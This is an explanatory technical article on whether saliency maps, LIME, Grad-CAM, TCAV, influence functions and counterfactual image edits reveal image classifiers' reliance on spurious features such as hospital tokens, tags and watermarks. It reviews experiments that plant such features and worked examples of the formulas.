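# Evaluating saliency and image-editing explanation methods for detecting spurious features

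## What is a spurious feature, and how could an explanation reveal that a classifier uses one?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". Most are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets the weights. It runs through a large collection of labelled images and adjusts the weights wherever the output disagrees with the label. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained theirs on 1.2 million photographs from a 1,000-class version of ImageNet, a public image collection.

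The picture enters as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. At the other end the network produces a score $S_c$ for every class $c$, and a last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the classifier predicts the class with the higher score. A class's probability can rise just because the other scores fall, so many explanation methods use the score instead.

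Engineers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on images kept out of training. These images tend to come from the same source as the training images, so both sets share the source's accidental regularities. As Delzer and Bender (2026) describe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, a classifier that relies on such a regularity scores well throughout development but fails on images without it. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up signals unrelated to the sums. In one well-known case, a classifier predicted "horse" from a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

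*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) distinguishes core visual features, which are always part of the object, from spurious ones, which tend to appear alongside the object without being part of it. Fingers are spurious for the class "band aid". Green pasture is spurious for "cow", and a classifier that depends on pasture will fail on a cow standing on a beach. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the meaning of the label rather than on the pixels (snow is spurious for "wolf" and core for "snowfield"), so a person has to decide. For *Salient ImageNet*, five crowd workers voted on whether each feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background.

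In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to rely on a spurious feature. They taught it to tell wolves from huskies using just 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. They then showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and 12 people mentioned snow as a possible cause. After the same people also saw explanations that marked the influential parts of the image, 25 mentioned snow, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Some of this change might have come from simply looking at the predictions a second time, and nearly half of the participants had suspected the snow before they saw any explanations.

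The medical example is less tidy because nobody planted the spurious feature. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen one without (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images, ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those two and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

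The X-rays contain many clues to where they were taken. The team trained a second network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps of this network highlighted a small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right.

### Correlation, varying output and reliance

The heatmaps over the token came from the network that identified hospitals, so they don't show that the pneumonia network used the token to diagnose patients. Only evidence about the pneumonia network could show that. Delzer and Bender, retelling what seems to be this study, nevertheless describe a pneumonia model that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers. Three claims are often confused here, and each needs its own evidence.

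The weakest claim is that the feature correlates with the label in the data. Anyone can check this by counting, without a classifier, and the prevalence figures above show the correlation in the hospital's data.

A classifier's output can vary with a feature that the classifier doesn't use. Output varies with a feature if, over a set of unaltered images, the classifier gives higher pneumonia scores where the feature is present. A perfect detector that used only the lungs and answered 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise would average 0.342 on Mount Sinai images and 0.012 on NIH images. Its output would therefore vary with the hospital, and with every token or scanner peculiar to one hospital, although it used none of them. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) proposes to detect confounding by testing how well one can predict a suspected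 feature from the classifier's output. This test is useful for flagging possible confounding, but it can't show whether the classifier uses the feature.

The strongest claim is that a classifier relies on a feature, meaning that its output would change if that feature changed and everything else stayed the same. For the token, the comparison is with an image of the same patient and lungs, taken with the same scanner, but without the token. Such an image may not exist, which is why reliance is harder to establish than the other two claims.

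Some evidence is nearly as strong but doesn't include that image. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network relied on something specific to the hospital, and relied on it more when the hospital better predicted pneumonia. It does not single out the token, though, and the team found signs of which hospital an image came from in most parts of the image.

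Another approach is to break the correlation in the test images. *An Adversarial Approach* describes an earlier case in which researchers rebalanced the test set of a hip-fracture classifier for age, gender, scanner model, hospital department and similar variables. The classifier then did no better than chance, so it can't have been relying much on the fracture itself.

Testing a classifier at another hospital does not catch every spurious feature. Zech and colleagues point out that doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is far easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. Because this treatment is much the same everywhere, a classifier that detects tubes could pass tests at many hospitals and still be of little use in an emergency department, where patients have no tube yet.

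All of this assumes that someone already suspects the token, the tube or the snow. An investigator can test a suspected feature, but an unknown one must first be found. Singla and Feizi object that most earlier work had people list the suspected features in advance, so any feature nobody thought of went untested. The X-ray study gives an example that would have been hard to anticipate. A network could tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy. The team learned why only after looking through the images by hand. The emergency department used another manufacturer's machines, and its images were archived with inverted colours and distinctive lettering.

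Saliency maps owe much of their appeal to this problem, since computing one requires no list.

### How a saliency map is computed

A saliency map gives every pixel or region of an image a score for how much it mattered to the prediction, and software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture. The definition of "mattered" varies between methods.

Simonyan and colleagues started from the simplest possible classifier, one whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$. There the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A neural network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, with the derivative of the score as the weights:

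$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The software runs the image forward through the network to get the score, then uses backpropagation, the procedure also used in training, to work backwards through the layers and find how much a tiny change in each input number would change that score. This gives each pixel three derivatives, one per colour. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest of the three, so the map doesn't show which colour mattered or whether increasing it would raise or lower the score.

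Computing this input gradient takes only one backward pass per image, but it describes the effect of tiny changes, whereas a spurious feature is present or absent as a whole. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate the problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the input no importance, even though it is the network's only input.

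Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, is to collect gradients along the way. The user picks a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of everything, normally a black picture, and the method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image $x$. For input number $i$ the attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

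where $F$ is the network's output for the class. Computers replace the integral with a sum over $m$ equal steps, which *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) writes as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx \frac{x_i - x'_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

For the one-input network with baseline 0 and five steps, the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the attribution is $\frac{2}{5} \times 2 = 0.8$. With 101 steps it is 0.99, and as the number of steps grows it approaches 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions over all the pixels add up in this limit to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that the method takes 20 to 300 runs of the network.

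The choice of baseline can hide a spurious feature. If a pixel equals its baseline value, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero, so its attribution is zero too. With a black baseline, a pure black border or label gets no importance, however strongly the classifier depends on it.

The comparisons often include two variations on the gradient. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise, because raw gradients can change sharply between images that look identical to a person. Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), runs the backward pass but blocks the signal at every ReLU unit that was inactive or that receives a negative gradient. The resulting picture is crisper but is no longer a true gradient.

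Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works from inside the network. A convolutional network, the type behind most of these experiments, passes the image through layers of small pattern detectors, and each detector $k$ in the last such layer produces a coarse grid $A^k$ that records how strongly it responded at each place. Grad-CAM first finds how much the class score $y^c$ depends on each detector, by averaging the gradient over the $Z$ cells of its grid:

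$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the grids with these weights, sets the negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the photograph:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

The grid was 14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a small tag appears as a blur that includes its surroundings. The last step also discards negative totals, so a feature that counts against a class is missing from that class's map.

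LIME, the method behind the husky explanations, needs no access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro and colleagues divide the image into super-pixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike, and describe any version of the image by a list $z'$ of ones and zeros: one for a patch left as it was, zero for a patch greyed out. The software makes many versions with random patches grey, runs the classifier $f$ on each version $z$, and fits a weighted sum $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ to the outputs. Versions closer to the original image $x$ count for more, through a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that shrinks with distance:

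$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Limiting the number of patches keeps the explanation readable; Ribeiro and colleagues used ten in their image example. In an invented example, a photograph has two patches, a dog and some snow. The probability of "wolf" is 0.90 with both visible, 0.85 with only the snow, 0.10 with only the dog and 0.05 with neither. The fitted model has a constant of 0.05 and weights of 0.80 for the snow and 0.05 for the dog, so LIME would highlight the snow.

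LIME is therefore a saliency method built from edits. Like other saliency methods, it ranks regions of an image, but it computes the ranking from altered copies with some regions greyed out. Before LIME, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of an image to find out which ones the classification needed. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to using such perturbations to evaluate saliency maps, and their objection applies to these methods too. A score may drop simply because the training data contained nothing like the altered image.

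*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) divides explanation methods into those that propagate a signal back through the network and those that perturb the input, such as LIME. Its own method also perturbs the input, but it starts from a formal definition of a cause. A pixel is a cause of the classification if there is a set of other pixels such that masking all or part of the set doesn't change the predicted class, but masking the whole set together with the pixel does.

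The clause about other pixels matters when either of two features is enough for the prediction. Suppose an X-ray carries two such tokens. Masking either one alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one feature at a time would find that neither is a cause. Under the definition, both are causes (treating each token as a single pixel), because once one is masked, masking the other changes the prediction. The definition still depends on the masking colour, though, and it concerns pixels rather than the things they depict.

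### Why a bright region is not yet an answer

Suppose every bus in a set of training photographs happens to have a sticker in the lower left corner. The sticker is a red disc with fine stripes in a darker red. Three classifiers learn to use it. One adds 3 points to the "bus" score for red in that corner, another for fine stripes there, and the third for a disc. Here is how each classifier's score changes when somebody edits the picture.

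| Change to the corner | Classifier using colour | Classifier using texture | Classifier using shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey out the whole corner | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Make the sticker blue, stripes kept | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the stripes with plain red | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Trim the disc to a square | 0 | 0 | −3 |

LIME tests only the first row, and if the corner is one super-pixel, it produces the same map for all three classifiers. Grad-CAM would do little better because its grid is coarse. A fine-grained gradient map might give a hint, perhaps by highlighting the rim of the disc for the shape classifier, but a viewer would have to know how to interpret it. The maps all correctly highlight the corner, even though each classifier uses a different spurious feature.

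Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to separate doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the face and hairstyle, so they inferred that it had learned a gender stereotype. The maps alone could not establish that, because the network might have been using age, expression or a cap covering the hair. Much of the support came from counting the training pictures, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they added male nurses and female doctors and retrained the network, accuracy went from 82% to 90%, though the 90% was measured on a more balanced test set.

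Singla and Feizi show a heatmap that covers both a cougar and the wires beside it. The heatmap alone doesn't show which of the two produced the network's response. Another technique, which exaggerates whatever the network is responding to, suggested it was the wires.

Other spurious features are not confined to one part of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME could never explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. The network that identified hospitals relied partly on features of this kind. Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 squares and found that, on average, about 36 of them were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. An investigator can learn little from a map that is bright nearly everywhere.

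### Ranking other things, and editing

Saliency maps, concept activation methods and influence functions are all ranking methods, which order candidates by a score, normally without altering an image. Saliency maps score pixels. Concept activation methods score concepts that people can name, such as "stripes", by how sensitive the classifier is to them, and influence functions score training examples by their effect on a prediction.

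One can also rank the images in a dataset by how strongly they activate a single unit of the classifier. Singla and Feizi did this for units in the last layer before the class scores. They showed crowd workers the five images that activated each unit most, with heatmaps over the parts that the unit responded to, and the workers voted on whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object. The workers reviewed 1,160 unit-class pairs across 232 ImageNet classes and judged the feature spurious in 160 of them. They found at least one spurious feature in 93 of the classes. The procedure doesn't require a list of suspected features, but Singla and Feizi warn that it may miss features that can't be located in an image, such as gender or race.

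The procedure depends on a special sort of network, which needs some explaining. An adversarial example is an image with a perturbation too slight for a person to notice that makes a classifier confidently wrong; Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog in this way, and a 2014-era network, VGG-16, called it an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. An adversarially trained (or "robust") classifier has practised on such perturbed images with their correct labels, so that small perturbations no longer easily change its answer. Its internal units tend to match things that people can recognise, and changing an image to excite one of them produces a visible change instead of invisible noise, but it is less accurate on ordinary images. (*An Adversarial Approach* uses "adversarial training" in another sense, for making a pneumonia classifier's output independent of the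 angle of the X-ray.)

Editing methods apply the definition of reliance directly by altering a feature and comparing the classifier's output before and after, as in the lower three rows of the sticker table. Greying out a patch removes everything in that patch, whereas a good edit changes only one property, such as turning the sticker blue while keeping its stripes. The edited picture is called a counterfactual image, and the comparison is evidence about reliance only to the extent that the edit left everything else the same.

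An investigator can also work in the opposite direction, by specifying the outcome and using an image generator to make the changes. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) does this with chest X-rays. Its generator, DiffChest, started from an X-ray without a given disease and produced a version with it, and human readers then checked what else had appeared. DiffChest typically added catheters, drainage tubes, device wiring and the wire loops that surgeons use to close a breastbone, which are common in patients being treated for a disease but are not part of the disease itself.

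## Do saliency maps and other rankings reveal a feature planted in the training data?

To test whether an explanation method finds spurious features, researchers need a classifier that they know relies on one. Real hospital data seldom provide such a classifier, so they plant a feature themselves. They might paste a tag onto the training images of one class, train a classifier, and confirm that it has learned to use the tag. A useful explanation of this classifier should differ from an explanation of one that ignores the tag.

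In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) applied this test to saliency maps and two other ranking methods, TCAV and influence functions.

### How TCAV ranks concepts and influence functions rank training examples

Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, in 2018. The investigator chooses a concept and collects some images that show it, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and some that don't. The network turns each image into a list of numbers at some layer $l$, the activations $a_l$, and the investigator trains a simple linear classifier to tell the two sets of lists apart. The direction at right angles to that classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, $v_c$. Moving an image's activations in this direction makes them more like those of a tagged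 image. For one image, the sensitivity of the class score to the concept is

$$S_c = \nabla_{a_l} f(a_l)\cdot v_c$$

where $f$ is the rest of the network, from layer $l$ to the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive.

Suppose a layer holds two numbers per image. Tagged X-rays average (3, 1) there and untagged ones (1, 1), so the concept vector points in the direction $v_c = (1, 0)$. If the gradient of the "pre-puberty" score at some image is (0.5, 2), the sensitivity is $0.5 \times 1 + 2 \times 0 = 0.5$. If 80 of 100 pre-puberty X-rays have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a concept with a slight but consistent effect can outrank one with a large but less consistent effect.

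The result also depends on whether $v_c$ captures only the tag. If most of the tagged X-rays show young hands, the vector will partly represent youth. Delzer and Bender therefore recommend taking both sets of images from the same class. They also describe an alternative that is less sensitive to noise: dividing the covariance between the activations and the concept labels by the variance of the labels. For a concept that is either present or absent, this equals the difference between the average activations of the two sets.

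Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed using influence functions on neural networks in 2017. The method estimates how the classifier's error on one test image would change if a particular training image counted for slightly more:

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i)$$

Here $x_t$ is the test image, $x_i$ the training image and $\theta$ the network's weights. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the output is from the correct label, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which determine how far the weights would move.

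The formula is easier to follow for a model that has a single weight $\theta$, always predicts $\theta$, and has a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. Training on the values 1, 2 and 6 sets $\theta$ to their mean, 3. The gradient is $3 - 5 = -2$ for a test value of 5 and $3 - 6 = -3$ for the training value 6, and the second derivative is 1. The influence of the 6 is therefore $-(-2)(-3) = -6$, so giving the 6 more weight in training would reduce the test error. The influence of the 1 is $+4$, so giving it more weight would increase the error.

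To use the ranking, an investigator would choose a test image and look at the training images with the most influence on it. If the test X-ray and all the top-ranked training images have a tag, the investigator could reasonably suspect that the tag is a spurious feature.

Influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues trained a simpler linear model to imitate each network and calculated influence on the linear model instead. The outputs of the two models had a correlation of 0.87, so the results below are for a close approximation of each network.

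### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment they planted one feature in one class, either a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They trained a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network.

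Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the classifier will use it. The team therefore took images that lacked the feature and that the classifier did not assign to the planted class $j$, added the feature, and counted how often the prediction switched to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{prediction is } j \text{ with the feature} \,\big|\, \text{prediction is not } j \text{ without it}\big)$$

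A classifier counted as reliant if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three features. Measuring the spurious score is itself an editing method, so these experiments test the rankings against the result of an edit. That edit is unusually trustworthy because the experimenters add to the test images exactly what they added to the training images.

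The saliency methods were the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The team compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. For a classifier that relied on the planted feature, the true explanation was a map that highlighted only that feature.

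Their known-signal measure compares a reliant classifier's map of an image containing the feature with the true explanation. The false-alarm measure compares the two classifiers' maps of such an image, and a variant compares the normal classifier's map with the true explanation. The cause-for-concern measure compares the two classifiers' maps of an image without the feature, which is all that an investigator would have if the feature were unknown and absent from the images at hand. A high value there is bad news, since it means that the reliant classifier's maps look normal. For the tag, the four methods gave these ranges:

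| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant classifier and true explanation, tagged images | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal classifier and true explanation, tagged images | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Reliant and normal classifiers, tagged images | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Reliant and normal classifiers, untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

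The top row alone does not show that saliency maps work, even for a visible feature, because the maps of classifiers that did not use the tag also resembled the true explanation, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81. On hand X-rays, the reliant classifier still scored higher with every method, by 0.09 to 0.21. On dog photographs, the difference almost disappeared, so a map that highlighted the tag gave almost no evidence of whether the classifier used it. With the input gradient, the normal classifier scored higher on dogs than the reliant one, at 0.76 compared with 0.71.

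The blur was even harder to detect. When it was present and the classifier relied on it, similarity to the true explanation was only 0.13 to 0.35. (An appendix to the paper gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison on hand X-rays, but it doesn't define the label it uses, so the exact figures are uncertain.) Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar result from *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), in which Yilun Zhou and colleagues also controlled which training features a classifier depended on. Zhou's team tested several saliency methods on visible and non-visible features and found them ineffective for the non-visible ones.

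One possible reason for such failures is how the classifiers were trained. Adebayo and colleagues, who did not train any of their classifiers adversarially, cite earlier work in which input gradients highlighted the features that adversarially trained classifiers relied on, but not those that ordinary classifiers relied on.

### Whether the maps change when the tag is absent

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that saliency maps give no warning of an unknown tag. The results support this only for Guided Backpropagation, which had similarity scores of 0.64 to 0.75. The other three methods scored 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity or barely above it on the team's scale. So with those three methods, the reliant classifier's maps looked different from the normal classifier's, even on images with no tag.

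The paper does not report how similar the maps from two normal classifiers are, so it is unclear whether that difference means anything. Normal classifiers trained from different random starting weights will also produce somewhat different maps. If their similarity is typically 0.8, a value of 0.35 is a strong sign that something has changed, but if it is also typically 0.35, the maps show no effect of the tag. The team trained five classifiers of each kind, so it could have made this comparison.

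Guided Backpropagation's high values probably don't show that it is reliable either. Adebayo and colleagues cite several studies in which methods of its type produced nearly the same picture regardless of the weights in the network's later layers. Such a method would tend to draw a sharp-edged tag for any classifier, which fits both Guided Backpropagation's best score in the top row and its high scores for normal classifiers.

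In practice, an investigator has one classifier and no normal counterpart to compare it with. A difference between the two models' saliency maps would therefore not help much unless the classifier's map also looked wrong on its own.

TCAV did better on false alarms. For hand X-rays, the team tested the planted features along with concepts that a radiologist would look at, such as the finger joints and the wrist. When they tested the tag or the stripe, the scores showed that the reliant classifier used it and raised no false alarm for the normal classifier. TCAV struggled to detect the blur even when the team tested it as a concept. When they compared only the scores for the anatomical concepts, a statistical test found no significant difference between reliant and normal classifiers. This doesn't prove that there was no difference, but an investigator who never thought to test the tag would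 have no evidence from these scores that the classifier relied on it.

The team also considered ACE, a method that avoids drawing up the list by hand. It cuts images into segments and uses groups of similar segments as concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images examined and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

Influence functions had a different weakness. For a test image with the planted tag, the reliant classifier's top-ranked training images included more with the tag, which is useful to an investigator who already suspects it. But the rankings also scored better on a common check, the share of top-ranked images from the test image's own class. Every training image with the tag came from one class, so a classifier that matched images by their tags looked more consistent. An investigator who trusted this check would have gained confidence in the faulty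 classifier.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, while 52 had no familiarity with the field. The participants saw predictions with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or no explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features and left the other uninformed. The median ratings were as follows:

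| Explanation | Normal classifier, uninformed | Normal classifier, informed | Reliant classifier, uninformed | Reliant classifier, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants with TCAV scores rejected the reliant classifier, with a median of 2. The researchers therefore call all of the methods ineffective for uninformed users. Kim, who introduced TCAV, is also an author of this study.

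SmoothGrad and TCAV seem to have made uninformed participants a little more wary of the classifier that relied on the planted feature, though not wary enough to reject it. Without an explanation, these participants gave both classifiers a 4. With either method, they still gave the normal classifier a 4 but lowered the reliant one to 3, and the paper marks those lower ratings as statistically significant. Influence functions lowered both ratings to 3, which looks more like general caution.

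However, medians on a five-point scale are a coarse measure. Informed participants who saw no explanation gave the classifier that relied on the planted feature a median rating of 4 and the other classifier a 3, although nothing in the design favoured the first. The ratings also measure willingness to recommend a classifier, so a 3 doesn't show that anyone had noticed the planted feature.

### Information that people do not see

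An explanation might contain evidence that a classifier relies on a planted feature, even if people overlook it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the person with a second classifier. They trained 100 image classifiers on data with a planted feature and 100 on data without it. Using explanations from 70 of each kind, they trained the second classifier to guess whether an explanation came from a reliant classifier or a normal one. They tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 classifiers. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

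The images were simple computer-drawn shapes from two public collections, dSprites and 3dshapes, and the planted features were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. Heatmaps made with Integrated Gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83 on dSprites and 0.99 to 1.00 on 3dshapes. A method that ranks training examples scored 0.80 to 0.89 on dSprites and 0.68 to 0.87 on 3dshapes. A concept method did worst, scoring 0.57 to 0.74 across both collections.

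The most surprising scores came from images that were outside the planted class and did not contain the planted feature. On 3dshapes, the second classifier still identified the source of the heatmap with an accuracy of 0.98 to 1.00, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person. Its accuracy on dSprites was 0.59 to 0.69.

This result agrees with the low similarities that Adebayo and colleagues measured on untagged images, and it suggests that those differences were not all random. But it doesn't provide a detector for unknown features, because the second classifier learned from 70 classifiers known to rely on one particular feature, and an investigator who could assemble such a collection would already know what to look for. The normal classifiers had also trained on clean images, so the second classifier may have learned to recognize other effects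 of the altered training data as well as reliance on the feature. Classifiers that had seen the planted feature equally often in every class would have been a better comparison.

Cardozo and colleagues also challenged the measurements in the earlier study. They found that artificial heatmaps of pure noise scored at least 0.965 on all three of that study's measures, about the same as ideal heatmaps, but 0.51 on the Explainer Divergence Score. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, had found an SSIM of almost zero between two random images. The difference probably arises because SSIM includes constants that depend on the assumed range of pixel values, so two maps whose values are tiny compared with that range score as nearly identical. SSIM values from the two studies are therefore not comparable, and thresholds such as 0.75 for "high" similarity deserve little weight.

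### A watermark that is bright in every map

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made the better comparison in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the confounded setting, a translucent watermark covered part of the image for 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced setting, it appeared on half of the images of each animal, so it did not help predict the label. In the third setting, no training images had a watermark.

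The networks trained in the confounded setting relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained in the balanced setting scored about 0.89 on both test sets.

The team then made saliency maps of the same test images with and without the watermark and measured how bright the watermarked area was compared with the whole image. The ratio was around 1 without the watermark and, regardless of how the network had been trained, around 2 with it. The presence of the watermark explained 42% to 72% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method and the settings compared, while whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced setting explained only 2% to 3%. Four of the five methods gave almost indistinguishable distributions for those two settings, and the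 watermark was brightest for networks trained without watermarked images.

The maps resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all. Some methods also responded to brightness. When the team reversed the pixel scale of the same pictures, so that dark pixels had high values, the networks classified equally well. But in the maps from Gradient SHAP (a relative of Integrated Gradients) and one other method, the watermarked area became dimmer than average. This is the baseline problem again, because reversing the scale turns the black baseline white.

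Processing a watermark can also help a network classify images when the watermark carries no information about the label. Suppose one pixel records the animal's brightness plus the watermark's, $p_1 = a + w$, and another records only the watermark's, $p_2 = w$. The best way to recover the animal's brightness is to calculate $p_1 - p_2 = a$. A gradient map gives both pixels equal importance, but adding or removing the watermark changes both by the same amount and doesn't change the output, so the network doesn't rely on the watermark. Researchers call such a feature a suppressor. Suppression can't be the main reason the maps highlight watermarks here, because they highlighted them most for networks trained on images without watermarks.

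The study may have underestimated saliency maps. Clark and colleagues discarded the sign of each score, which can show whether a feature counts for or against a class. Delzer and Bender planted a bold watermark on most smiling faces and a fainter one on most others, and their heatmaps showed a bold watermark as evidence for "smiling" and against "not smiling". The cat-and-dog networks also relied only partly on the watermark, and stronger reliance might have produced a clearer difference.

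Another experiment by Clark and colleagues weakens this last objection. They darkened animal photographs and lightened vehicle photographs, and networks trained on these images relied on lightness so heavily that their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the pattern disappeared. The importance of the lightness channel still depended mainly on how light the test image was, except with Deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation. Deconvolution gave altered images more importance only when lightness had predicted the label in training.

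All five methods gave the watermark slightly higher values in the confounded setting than in the balanced one, and the difference was statistically significant across thousands of images. So the maps carry some information about reliance on the watermark, as Cardozo and colleagues found, but not enough to judge it from one image. Adebayo and colleagues advise confirming a suspected visible feature by making maps of images that contain it, but a watermark that is bright in the map confirms little unless one knows how bright it would be for a classifier that ignores it.

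### Background saliency as a sign of overfitting

Investigators often summarize a saliency map by the share of importance that falls on the object. They take a low share to mean that the classifier has overfitted, learning background patterns peculiar to its training data. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, tested this assumption with computer-generated images of 82 kinds of German traffic sign. Half of their training sets showed each sign in its usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and the other half used random backgrounds.

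They used Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP, like LIME, blanks out patches of the image in many combinations. As expected, both methods usually assigned more importance to the background in networks trained with realistic backgrounds. The share of importance on the sign fell by 0.005 to 0.026 in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP, and by up to 0.128 in seven of nine with Grad-CAM.

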